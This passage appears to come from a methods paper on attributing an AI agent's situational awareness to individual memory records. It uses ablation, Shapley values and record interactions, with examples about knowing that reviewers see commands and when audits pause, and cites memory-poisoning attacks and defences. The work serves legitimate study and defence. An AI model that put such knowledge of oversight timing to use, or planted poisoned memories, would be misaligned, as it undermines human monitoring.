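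Even when every record appears often, the log cannot determine the value of any record if the program always retrieves the same number of them. Behnam (2026) proves this in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, using the Shapley value, which is a record's average added effect over all orders of introducing the records. In the simplest case, each record adds a fixed amount whatever else is in the prompt, and that amount is its value.

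Take four records, A, B, C and D, and a log with six runs, one for each possible pair. Let $b$ be the score with no records and $w_i$ the amount that record $i$ adds. A run with records $i$ and $j$ has the expected score

$$b + w_i + w_j$$

Six runs look like enough to find five unknown numbers. But suppose the experimenter raises every record's value by $s$ and lowers $b$ by $2s$. The expected score becomes

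$$(b - 2s) + (w_i + s) + (w_j + s) = b + w_i + w_j$$

The score is the same for every pair and every choice of $s$. Two very different accounts can therefore fit the log equally well:

| Quantity | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no records | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Added by A | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Added by B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Added by C | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Added by D | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Score with A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
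| Score with C and D | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score with A alone | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In the first account C and D add nothing, and in the second each adds 0.2. The log determines only the differences between what records add, such as A adding 0.2 more than B. With $k$ records per run the same argument works if $b$ falls by $ks$, so a longer log does not help. Behnam proves that the result also holds when records interact.

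Runs with different numbers of records can distinguish between the accounts. Behnam adds one run with a single record and one with three. For the single record, the altered numbers give a prediction of $b + w_i - s$, which matches the original prediction only if $s$ is zero. The empty-store baseline is an even simpler test in this example because it measures $b$ directly. If the agent scores 0.4 with no records, the first account is right. A program that always retrieves six records never produces such a run in ordinary use.

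Behnam checked 55 configurations of fourteen standard memory benchmarks and found that their logs were not enough to determine the value of a single record. This was partly because the number of records was fixed, and partly because most benchmarks give each question, document or conversation its own store.

Behnam's method, LEDGER, first uses the retrieval counts to work out which values can be determined from a log, and reports the others as undetermined. It also merges records that the program always retrieved together for the same questions, since the log can be used to determine at most their combined value.

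LEDGER can also change retrieval to make future logs more informative. Behnam tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions each need evidence from several documents, by pooling the records into one store and retrieving three, five or eight at a time. Ordinary retrieval still determined only 0.001 of the values, because each question's larger sets always contained its smaller ones. When LEDGER filled about 40% of the places with the relevant records it had retrieved least often, it determined 0.797 of them. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.7 on LoCoMo.

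The determined values still describe associations between retrieval and success, because the program chooses records partly by their relevance to the question. Behnam acknowledges this limit. A log is more useful for the first factor in Behnam and Wang's product, which is how often the program retrieves R1, and counting retrievals doesn't require scores. An experiment is still needed to measure R1's effect once the program retrieves it.

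### Matching the intervention to the question

To find out what the deployed agent would know without R1, the experimenter should edit the store and let retrieval run normally. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a store edit with a clear result, although the edit concerned a skill rather than situational awareness. Agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes in memory files. One of their goals was to build as many towers as possible, and the world began with enough blocks for two. Almost all of the 13 agents discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files and ran the agent five times on each of four goals. Its average tower count fell from six to two, and its scores on the other goals did not change.

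The probe question can distort the results of a store edit by changing which memories are retrieved. "Who, if anyone, sees the commands you run?" may retrieve R1 because the words are similar, while a request to clear a full disk would not. The experimenter would then measure what the agent can recall when asked about reviewers, which may be far more than it has in its prompt as it works. To measure what the agent has in its prompt as it works, the experimenter can retrieve memories based on the task and then ask the question without a new search.

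To find out what R1 can teach, the experimenter should edit the prompt, because this works even for a record that the program never retrieves. *ConMem* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind for deciding which memories a system should keep. The system answers three questions with and without access to one memory. The memory should help with the first question, is irrelevant to the second, and would be a mistake to rely on for the third because circumstances have changed. For R4, the experimenter might state in the third question that audits no longer take place during the pause. An agent that still schedules around the pause is repeating the record without checking whether it applies.

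An experimenter who removes a record from the prompt also has to decide whether to leave its place empty or let retrieval refill it. Suppose R1 holds the last of the six places, R2, the summary written from R1, ranks seventh, and the agent scores 0.9 with R1 in the prompt. If the experimenter keeps the other five records fixed and leaves the place empty, the score might fall to 0.2, which would mean that R1 contributed 0.7 in that prompt. If retrieval fills the place with R2, the score might fall only to 0.85, which would mean that deleting R1 lowers the deployed agent's score by 0.05.

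Deleting memories can bring others into the prompt even when the agent doesn't search for them. Claude Code loads only the beginning of a long notes file, so deleting ten lines from the top can cause ten later lines to be loaded. An experimenter who wants to keep the other loaded lines the same could replace the deleted ones with ten lines of routine notes.

Agents that can search their own memory make both kinds of edit harder to control. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), researchers deleted earlier tool output from coding agents' prompts, and the agents fetched the deleted content again. They did not fetch the remaining content more often, so this was a response to the deletion. If the maintenance agent can open its memory files, it may likewise fetch R1 from the store after the experimenter cuts it from the prompt. Removing R1 from the copied store as well prevents this. Store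 edits can also change the prompt in a way that Behnam and Wang's two equations leave out. An agent that begins by listing its memory directory may read the name of a file it never opens, and deleting the file removes that name from the prompt.

Even a record in the prompt may have no effect on what the agent does. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) built MemUse, a tool that follows individual records through an agent's work, and applied it to 8,000 logged attempts at software tasks, using three memory systems in four configurations. A judge model read each attempt and assessed whether a record was relevant, whether the agent acted on it and what followed. Depending on the configuration, 71.5% to 98.6% of the records in the average delivery were irrelevant. The agents left 51.3% to 79.7% of the relevant records unused, and acted on 0.40% to 4.08% of all records in the average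 delivery.

In 51.8% of the cases where agents acted on a record, they first did so at a later step than the one at which it arrived. This is another reason to ask probe questions at several points in a task. MemUse also found that Mem0 repeated 78.2% of its deliveries and another system repeated 88.4%, so the experimenter needs to check for other copies of a record before treating it as absent from the prompt.

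MemUse bases its verdicts on recorded behaviour, without a comparison run that leaves the record out. An agent that appears to follow a record might have done the same without it. A record that the judge marked as unused could also have changed the agent's beliefs without leading to a visible action. This second possibility matters more for situational awareness, because an agent that learns from R1 that people review its commands could keep working as before.

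Models seem to use retrieved records much more reliably when asked a direct question. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested nine combinations of storage and retrieval on LoCoMo, all with GPT-5-mini. Retrieval failures, including cases where the store no longer held enough detail, accounted for wrong answers to between 11% and 46% of the questions. The model had a relevant record and still answered wrongly on only 4% to 8% of questions. A model answering a direct question knows what to look for, but an agent repairing software has to notice for itself that a record matters. The maintenance agent may therefore use R1 when answering a probe question about reviewers and ignore it while clearing a disk.

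None of these studies measured situational awareness. The algebra carries over because it does not depend on what the records are about, but the failure rates may be quite different for records about oversight. Where the budget allows, the experimenter should edit both the store and the prompt, since the combination narrows down the explanation:

| Effect of deleting the record from the store | Effect of having the record in the prompt | Likely explanation |
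|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The agent learns the fact from this record in ordinary use |
| Near zero | Large | The program rarely retrieves the record, or another record takes its place |
| Near zero | Near zero | The record does not teach this fact, or the agent does not use it in this kind of task |
| Large | Near zero | The deletion changed something else, such as which record filled the empty place |

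The experimenter should compare the saved prompts from the two conditions before interpreting any result near zero. If the prompts are identical, the edit never reached the model.

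## Removing one record at a time

The simplest experiment is to remove one record, ask the probe questions again and see how far the score falls. This is an ablation, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes as removing one component and rerunning the evaluation without changing anything else. The maintenance agent has only ten records, so the program can load them all into the prompt, and every deletion changes what the model reads. With several hundred records, the experimenter would first have to check that the program retrieves the record at all.

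### The procedure in order

1. Take a snapshot of the agent, its memory store and its environment.
2. Choose the records to test, and decide how to alter each one.
3. Start copies of the agent from the snapshot with every record intact, and score their answers to the probe questions.
4. For each chosen record, restore the snapshot, alter only that record, and put the same questions to the same number of copies.
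5. Subtract each altered version's score from the intact version's score.

The last step gives the record's leave-one-out effect. If $M$ is the store, $r_i$ is the record and $S$ is the share of correct answers, the effect is

$$\Delta_i = S(M) - S(M \setminus \{r_i\})$$

A positive effect means that the agent knows less without the record. The effect can be negative if the record is false. In *Is this machine playing?*, removing a false belief from an agent's memory files improved its performance. A false record that nobody keeps the maintenance agent's command logs would probably have a negative effect too.

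If the experimenter can read the model's probabilities, there is a finer measure. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the formula behind AttriBoT, an existing method for tracing answers to passages in a prompt:

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X)$$

Here $X$ is the question, $Y$ a particular answer, $C$ the set of passages and $c_i$ the passage removed. The formula detects shifts too small to change the chosen answer, but it covers only one wording of that answer.

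The snapshot has to include the memory files, the search index, the system prompt, the exact model version, the state of the tools and the clock. If the intact version runs on a Monday and the altered version on a Tuesday, the different day, rather than the edit, may affect whether the agent mentions the pause at 02:00. Tools that act on the outside world are harder to restore. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a program that changes one step of an agent's run and continues from there. The paper leaves such tools out of scope and demonstrates the method with simulated ones. The maintenance agent would also need simulated servers, since restoring a snapshot can't undo a real restart.

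Two runs from the same perfect snapshot can still differ. Shah points out that hosted models give varying output even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the provider processes together. For this reason, *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* ran each agent five times with nothing deleted, even though the temperature was 0. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed repeats its output exactly.

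The experimenter also has to rerun the intact version instead of taking its score from old logs. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the poisoned records behind an agent's harmful output. It deletes one record, runs retrieval again, generates a new output and subtracts the new output's harm from the original's. But it starts from outputs already known to be harmful. Some of these would probably turn out harmless on a second run with nothing deleted, and the formula would attribute the difference to the deleted record. An experimenter would make the same mistake by picking an episode in which the maintenance agent happened to mention its reviewers and comparing it with new runs without R1. Shah's program avoids this by first resampling a step from the unchanged model to see how much the outcome varies by itself.

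Tan and colleagues set a good example by testing every record against the same unmodified store and deleting nothing permanently until they have ranked all the candidates. If R1 were still missing when the experimenter tested R2, the result would be the effect of removing both.

### Four ways to take a record out

Suppose R6, the error message with the host name, reads "Backup failed on web-14: disk full". The experimenter can remove the host name in four ways, each of which also changes something else.

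| Method | What R6 becomes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The prompt gets shorter, later records move up, and the agent no longer knows that a backup failed |
| Masking | A placeholder, or text hidden from the model | The agent can see that something is missing, or the model has to work across a gap |
| Replacement | A routine record of the same length | The agent loses the failed backup and gains an unrelated event |
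| Neutralisation | "Backup failed on the host: disk full" | The wording changes, and a hint may survive |

A visible placeholder may prompt the agent to look for the missing text. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, deleting tool output raised the agents' rate of rereading to as much as 7.5 times normal, even though the two most recent turns were left intact. Each deletion left a short note about it in the context, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the note from the effect of the missing content.

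The other kind of masking hides the record from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. Unlike deletion, it keeps all other text in its original position, but it can still greatly reduce accuracy. In a test reported in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026), the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a code number in 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its accuracy was between 0.96 and 0.99 with the irrelevant text visible, and between 0.48 and 0.54 with the same text masked. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that masking creates, which are of a kind that never occurs in training. Masking one record leaves a far shorter gap, so masking R6 might do very little harm. Still, ordinary filler did no harm in this test, so replacing the record is the safer choice.

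The filler that replaces a record can itself lower accuracy. In Liu's tests on MMLU questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. In the retrieval task, the most harmful filler was statements that competed with the evidence, especially those that gave a different code for the same item. A note about a print queue would therefore be a better replacement for R6 than a report that a backup failed on web-22, which might lead the agent to name the wrong host with confidence.

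Neutralisation disturbs the prompt least, but the experimenter has to guess which words matter. If R6 also contained a file path with "web-14" in it and the experimenter missed it, the agent would still know its host and R6 would look uninformative. Using both replacement and neutralisation helps to locate the source. If replacing R6 lowers the score but neutralising it does not, the agent is probably learning the host name from a part of R6 that was not neutralised.

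Rewriting a record may have an effect of its own, so the experimenter also needs a sham edit, which changes a record's wording or handling but not its information. For R6, this could be a reworded error message that still names web-14. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) used a similar control on two robot control systems. When the researchers replaced a robot's stored history with a reconstruction of that same history, the robot still succeeded in 95 of 96 runs. When they inserted the history of a run with the opposite target, the robot chose that run's target all 96 times and never succeeded. Replacing the history did almost no harm by itself, so the content must have caused the change in behaviour. A sham edit also helps control for agents noticing tampering, since they may react to any edit.

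### DriftGuard, the most developed design

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes single records to find which of an agent's retrieved memories is misleading it. In one example, a flight-booking agent has five memories in its prompt, including one that looks suspicious but is harmless. Only neutralising a different memory, which looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

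The procedure branches the agent's run just before an action. One branch continues with all the retrieved records as they are. For each record, another branch continues with only that record neutralised by the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its instructions are to remove malicious or unsafe directions, keep harmless facts and useful procedures, preserve the structure where possible and add nothing new. All the branches start with the same model, random seed, tool state and copy of the environment, and they run until the task ends.

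Pan and colleagues discard a pair of branches unless the rewrite removed the suspected content, kept the harmless meaning and left all other inputs unchanged. Without this rule, a failed rewrite would make the record appear to have no effect. The rule also limits the results to records that the model could rewrite cleanly. A record that discusses monitoring in every sentence might be highly informative but impossible to neutralise, so an experimenter studying situational awareness should report how many pairs failed for each record.

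Each surviving pair gets a score with four yes-or-no parts:

- **Action change**: the agent's next action uses a different tool, different arguments or a different sequence of calls.
- **Attack removal**: an attack succeeded with the original record and failed with the neutralised one.
- **Violation removal**: the agent broke a rule with the original record and not with the neutralised one.
- **Task recovery**: the user's task failed with the original record and succeeded with the neutralised one.

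The researchers run three pairs per record and take the majority verdict on each part.

Running a separate branch for every record is too slow for a live service, so they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the four verdicts. It reads the task, the history so far, the record in question and the other retrieved records, but nothing that happens after the branching point. The highest of its four predicted probabilities is the record's risk. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the other records, the predictor found these shares of the records that caused harm or changed the agent's actions:

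| Benchmark | Trained predictor | Claude Opus 5, given worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| AgentPoison | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| MPBench | 55.2% | 39.8% |

On AgentPoison, the predictor's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 without the history and to 0.79 with the history shuffled. A record's effect therefore seems to depend on when in the task the agent reads it.

Pan and colleagues then used the predictor as a defence, rewriting every record whose risk exceeded a set threshold. The defence had its largest effect against an attack that plants dormant memories, cutting the attack's success rate from 77.4% to 3.3% and raising the agent's success rate on its legitimate tasks from 11.5% to 56.1%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task, while replaying every branch took roughly 20 times as long.

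This method targets harmful memories, not situational awareness. R1 is a true record that contains no attack, so the parts of the score about attacks, violations and failed tasks would normally be negative for it. The agent may also learn from R1 without changing its next action. An experimenter could keep the branching, the neutralisation and the matched conditions, and replace the four-part score with probe questions. The predictor would rarely be worth building, since its training used about 6,800 to 9,300 labelled examples per benchmark in the defence tests.

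The experimenter would also have to branch earlier, before the agent first reads the record, which usually means at the start of a session. Pan and colleagues leave everything before the action unchanged. If the maintenance agent has already read R1 and written in its reasoning that people can see its commands, neutralising R1 afterwards leaves that sentence in place. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) measured how often such conclusions persist by having models reason about a passage, swapping in a version with a different answer, and asking for a final reply. Models that continued their own reasoning repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of cases, even though they had the new passage.

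Three repeats are also too few. If neutralising a record changes the agent's answer in 30% of pairs, a majority vote over three pairs would show no change about 78% of the time. Pan and colleagues found that more than three repeats did not improve their predictor, but it was trained on thousands of records, whereas a conclusion about one record has to be based on that record's own runs.

### How many runs the experiment needs

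Suppose that removing a record would lower a score from 0.9 to 0.7. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the record has no effect. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs per version:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

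Here $p_1$ is 0.9, $p_2$ is 0.7 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.8. For a 5% false-alarm rate, counting changes in either direction, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.842.

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.32} + 0.842\sqrt{0.30}\right)^2}{0.04} \approx 61.6$$

The experimenter therefore needs 62 runs of the intact version and 62 of the altered one. A run means asking one fresh copy one probe question.

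Testing all ten records gives ten chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each record then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, $z_\alpha$ rises to 2.807 and $n$ rises to 105. One intact version can serve for all ten comparisons, so the experiment has eleven versions:

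$$11 \times 105 = 1{,}155$$

Testing for a single item of knowledge, such as whether people review the agent's commands, takes 1,155 runs. The intact version and the ten versions with one record removed each get 21 runs for each of five wordings of the question. Sharing the intact version saves 945 runs compared with running a separate one for each record. But if its score comes out too low by chance, all ten effects will look smaller than they are.

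Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. With the same correction, detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 takes 338 runs per version, or 3,718 in total. The formula also assumes independent runs, but answers to the same wording tend to resemble one another. Extra runs make the score for the five chosen wordings more precise, but the experimenter can't tell from them whether a sixth wording would give the same result.

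### What removal shows for R5, R6 and R1

The scores below are invented for a case in which the system prompt does not name the model and the agent cannot run commands to look up its host.

| Record removed | Item of knowledge | Empty store | All ten records | Without this record | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R5 | The model version | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| R6 | The host name | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
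| R1 | People review the agent's commands | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The method works well for R5 and R6. Removing either record lowers the score to the empty-store baseline, so the other nine records alone do not give the agent this piece of knowledge. These effects hold only for this set-up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* stresses that any ablation result depends on the configuration in which it was obtained. For example, R5's effect would be zero if the system prompt also named the model.

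Removing a record measures how much an answer depends on it, not whether the answer came from it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether leave-one-out scores could identify the claims that a model had drawn from a supplied passage. Across six models, the AUROC was only between 0.541 and 0.667. If removing a record has no effect, the agent can therefore give the same answer without it, but may still have used it when it was present.

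Removing R1 also leaves the score unchanged. With 105 runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.08 to 0.08, which is narrow enough to rule out a large effect. R1 is still informative, because adding it alone to an empty store raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9.

Srivastava uses this reverse comparison, adding one record to an empty prompt, to choose which memories an agent should read. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, has a model answer each question three times: with no memory, with one candidate memory, and with a perturbed version of that memory. The memory's utility is the second score minus the first:

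$$\text{Utility}(m_i) = s_{\text{with}}^{(i)} - s_{\text{no}}$$

The third answer checks whether the benefit depends on details of the wording. On 87 questions about long conversations, the average utility was 0.307 for useful memories, −0.009 for irrelevant ones and −0.033 for harmful ones. The last figure is probably small because the model answered only 3.4% of the questions successfully without memory, so harmful memories could not lower its performance much. The complete method also chose useful memories and rejected harmful ones very accurately, but it could use labels that marked some memories as harmful, so that result is weaker evidence of what the comparison can do alone.

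The two comparisons give effects of 0.8 and 0.0 for R1, and both are valid. *MemCredit* (2026) defines a memory's effect relative to a chosen set of other memories. Removing a record from the full store is the special case in which that set contains all the others. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that neutralising one memory at a time does not capture interactions between memories.

The problem also arises in practice. Tan and colleagues audit a memory store by combining single deletions with a search for records that contradict similar ones. In their question-answering test with GPT-4o, deleting the records ranked most suspicious stopped every attack when at most 20% of the store was poisoned. At 25%, attacks still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 70% before the audit.

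## Records that carry the same knowledge or reveal it only together

Removing either R1 or R2 alone would leave the maintenance agent's score on whether people review its commands at 0.9, but removing both would lower it to 0.1. An experimenter who removed one record at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for all of the 0.8 that memory adds.

### Three forms of entanglement

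R1 and R2 are substitutes, because either one is enough for the agent to know the fact. R3 and R4 are complements, because the agent can work out the audit time only if it has both.

The other form of entanglement is descent, where the agent writes one record from another. The agent wrote R2 from R1, so the knowledge can remain after R1 is removed. But a record written from another can't always replace it. A vaguer summary of R1, such as "a reviewer sent some feedback", would not reveal that people see commands the agent never reported. Two records can also substitute for each other without either descending from the other, for example if two reviewers quoted different commands in different weeks.

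Substitutes are probably common in real stores. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run on the LoCoMo conversations in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns. The program shows the model earlier memories as it writes new ones, so a detail can pass from one summary to the next. Xie, Wang and colleagues point out in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) that some systems also keep the same information as a raw turn, an extracted fact and a compressed note.

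### Shapley values and interactions

To share out the 0.8, an experimenter has to score the agent with other combinations of records too. Let $v(S)$ be the score on one item of knowledge when the agent has only the records in the set $S$, and let $N$ be the full set of $n$ records. The Shapley value of record $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

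The bracket is the change in score from adding record $i$ to the records in $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order of all the records, exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in score when $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the records one at a time to an empty store. The changes along any one order add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the Shapley values also add up to that total.

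With two records there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

For R1, this is half of (0.9 − 0.1) plus half of (0.9 − 0.9), which is 0.4. For R3, it is half of (0.1 − 0.1) plus half of (0.9 − 0.1), which is also 0.4. The other eight records don't change these values if they add nothing to the item, because R1 still comes before R2 in half of all orders.

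The pairwise interaction separates the two cases. Strauß, Bing and Knoll (2026), in *Retrieval as Traversal*, define it for two memories and a background set $S$:

$$I_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

This is what record $j$ adds when $i$ is present, minus what it adds when $i$ is absent. A negative value means the records are redundant, and a positive value means they are complementary. With an empty background, R1 and R2 give 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, while R3 and R4 give 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8.

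| Measure | R1 and R2, on whether people review commands | R3 and R4, on the audit time |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score with only one of them | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The two leave-one-out effects add up to zero for the substitutes and to 1.6 for the complements, which is double what memory adds. The Shapley values add up to the correct total in both cases but are identical, so an experimenter who had only those values could not tell the cases apart. This matters because removing R3 alone stops the agent knowing the audit time, whereas removing R1 has no effect unless R2 is removed too.

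For a pair of records, the interaction also equals a record's leave-one-out effect minus the effect of adding that record to an empty store. For R1, that is 0.0 − 0.8 = −0.8. An experimenter who has measured both effects needs no further runs to calculate the interaction. In a store of ten records, a difference between the two effects still shows that the record interacts with at least one other, but not which one.

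This shortcut can fail when the two forms of entanglement combine. Suppose a weekly summary repeats the pause time from R3. Removing R3 doesn't change the score, because the summary remains, and neither does adding R3 to an empty store, because R4 is missing. R3 raises the score only when it is added after R4 and before the summary, which happens in one of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is about 0.13. The summary's value is also about 0.13, and R4's is about 0.53. The interaction between R3 and R4 is +0.8 without the summary and zero with it. Strauß and colleagues likewise note that two similar memories may be redundant in many contexts and complementary in many others.

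### MeClear

Ten records can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so researchers sample the orders at random. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find retrieved memories that make an agent answer wrongly. Its program then hides those memories for that question without changing the store.

Their theorem on redundant records covers two false memories. Either one lowers the score by $\Delta$, and having both lowers it no further. The leave-one-out effect of each memory is zero, because the other keeps the score down. The Shapley value of each is $-\Delta/2$, because whichever is added first causes the whole loss, and each is added first in half of the possible orders. If there are $r$ such interchangeable memories, each gets $-\Delta/r$. The same proof works for records that raise a score, which is why R1 and R2 each get half of 0.8.

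To estimate the values, MeClear draws $L$ random orders, adds the $K$ retrieved records one at a time and averages the changes. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error:

$$P\left(\max_i |\hat{\phi}_i - \phi_i| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 2K e^{-L\varepsilon^2/2}$$

By this formula, 1,199 orders are enough to estimate the values of all ten of the maintenance agent's records to within 0.1 with 95% probability. Yang and colleagues used 16 orders, for which the formula guarantees only an error of no more than about 0.8, too loose to be useful. But the formula allows for the worst case, and small samples did better in practice. The share of false memories that MeClear ranked at the top rose from 67.6% with four orders to 85.9% with 16.

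The limit also treats the measured score for each combination as exact, but each score comes from a few runs of a variable model. Running the agent once at every step of each sampled order, from the empty store to the full one, can account for both sources of error. Each order of ten records then takes 11 runs. For R1, about 205 orders would give a 95% confidence interval of ±0.08, as precise as the leave-one-out experiment with 105 runs per version. This takes 2,255 runs, roughly twice the 1,155 needed for leave-one-out, and produces Shapley values for all ten records.

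MeClear also estimates interactions from random orders. For each order, it computes $I_{ij}(S)$ for a pair of records, where the background $S$ is the set of records that come before both, and then averages over the orders. Yang and colleagues use these estimates only to diagnose how memories interact. They choose which memories to hide by Shapley value alone.

The method was tested on 745 cases built from ten LoCoMo conversations, with 1,115 false memories added. In 375 cases, a single false memory made the answer wrong. In 285 redundant cases, either of two false memories was enough to keep the answer wrong. In the other 85, two false memories made the answer wrong only when both were present.

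| Type of case | Method | False memories ranked at the top | Correct answers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false memory | Leave-one-out | 68.3% | 87.2% |
| One false memory | MeClear | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| Two redundant memories | Leave-one-out | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Two redundant memories | MeClear | 83.2% | 68.4% |

MeClear restored the correct answer in 82.3% of all cases, 25.5 percentage points more than leave-one-out. Almost all of this advantage came from the redundant cases. Where two memories were harmful only together, MeClear restored 91.8% of answers. Leave-one-out never selected exactly the right pair in these cases, which is odd, because removing either memory should have restored the answer and so identified both.

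The benefit seems to come from testing many combinations rather than from the Shapley value. ContextCite, an older method, removes random subsets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. It restored 81.5% of answers, a rate statistically indistinguishable from MeClear's. ProxySPEX, which models interactions between pairs, restored fewer (77.3%) but identified the exact set of false memories more often than MeClear did (54.2% of cases versus 47.0%).

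MeClear measures whether the agent answers a task correctly, not what it knows about its situation. An experimenter could replace task success with the score on a probe question and look for positive values instead of negative ones. The theorem and the error limit would still hold, since neither depends on what the score measures. The success rates might not hold, because Yang and colleagues kept only the 14.8% of their proposed false memories that behaved cleanly in repeated tests, and real records about oversight may be entangled less cleanly.

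### Removing records in groups

A store of 400 records contains 79,800 pairs, too many to test. It takes less work to sort the records into groups, by topic or origin, and test whole groups. With 20 groups of 20 records, the experimenter can remove each group in turn from the full store, then add each in turn to an empty one. Including the full and empty stores, that makes 42 versions to score.

Finding these records requires both removing groups and adding them to an empty store. If R1 and R2 fall into different groups, removing either group leaves the score at 0.9, but adding either one to an empty store raises it from 0.1 to 0.9. If R3 and R4 fall into different groups, adding either group alone doesn't raise the score, but removing either one lowers it.

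Splitting a group that matters and removing each half in turn fails for substitutes. For example, removing a group that contains R1, R2 and R4 might lower the monitoring score to 0.1. If the experimenter then removes only R1, and afterwards only R2, the score stays at 0.9 both times and the effect seems to have vanished.

It works better to keep the whole group out and put its records back one at a time. The experimenter leaves each record in if the score stays low, and takes it out again before trying the next if the score rises. R4 goes back without any effect, while R1 and R2 each bring the score up to 0.9, so both have to stay out. The procedure takes one test per record and ends with a set of removed records, none of which can be put back without restoring the knowledge. It assumes that adding a record never makes the agent know less, so a false record about oversight could lead to a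 wrong result.

Grouping by topic can also miss records. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary turns that together implied each secret without stating it. A model could not recover a secret from any one of these turns, but could recover 96% to 99% of the secrets when given all of them. The researchers then deleted the turns that stated each secret, everything derived from those turns, and ten more turns that a model chose from the top 20 search results. Given all the surviving evidence, models could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and model.

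Ten deletions would have been enough for every secret if the search had found the right turns. The search did particularly badly when the evidence linked different people or organisations and shared little wording with the request to forget. The maintenance agent's R3 would cause the same difficulty, because a search for records about audits would be unlikely to return a note about jobs pausing on Tuesdays. It is also worth grouping records by origin, such as everything the agent wrote in one week or everything from one user, because this doesn't depend on wording.

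Credit can also be divided among groups of records. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of dividing credit among the agents in a team, including the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the members of each group stay together. Suppose the agent had repeated R1 in seven summaries, and a second reviewer had quoted another command in a separate episode. All nine records would be substitutes, so each would have a Shapley value of about 0.09, and R1 and its summaries would get eight-ninths of the credit only because there are more of them. If R1 and its summaries form one group and the second episode another, the Owen value gives each group 0.4.

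Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out was as good as methods that test many combinations at identifying the most important agents in a team, and used between a twelfth and a half of the computation. This result probably won't hold for memory, because agents in a team usually have different roles, whereas a memory system makes copies of its own records.

They also tested a method that takes even less computation, asking a language model to predict how the team would do without a given agent. On a planning benchmark, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed. An experimenter should therefore be wary of asking a model which records the maintenance agent could do without.

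### Removing a record with everything derived from it

If the memory system logs which records it used to write each new one, the experimenter can follow these links from R1 and remove everything derived from it. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) compares this method with deleting only the record itself. The method retires every summary whose recorded sources include the deleted record, then rebuilds the summary from its other sources if it had any.

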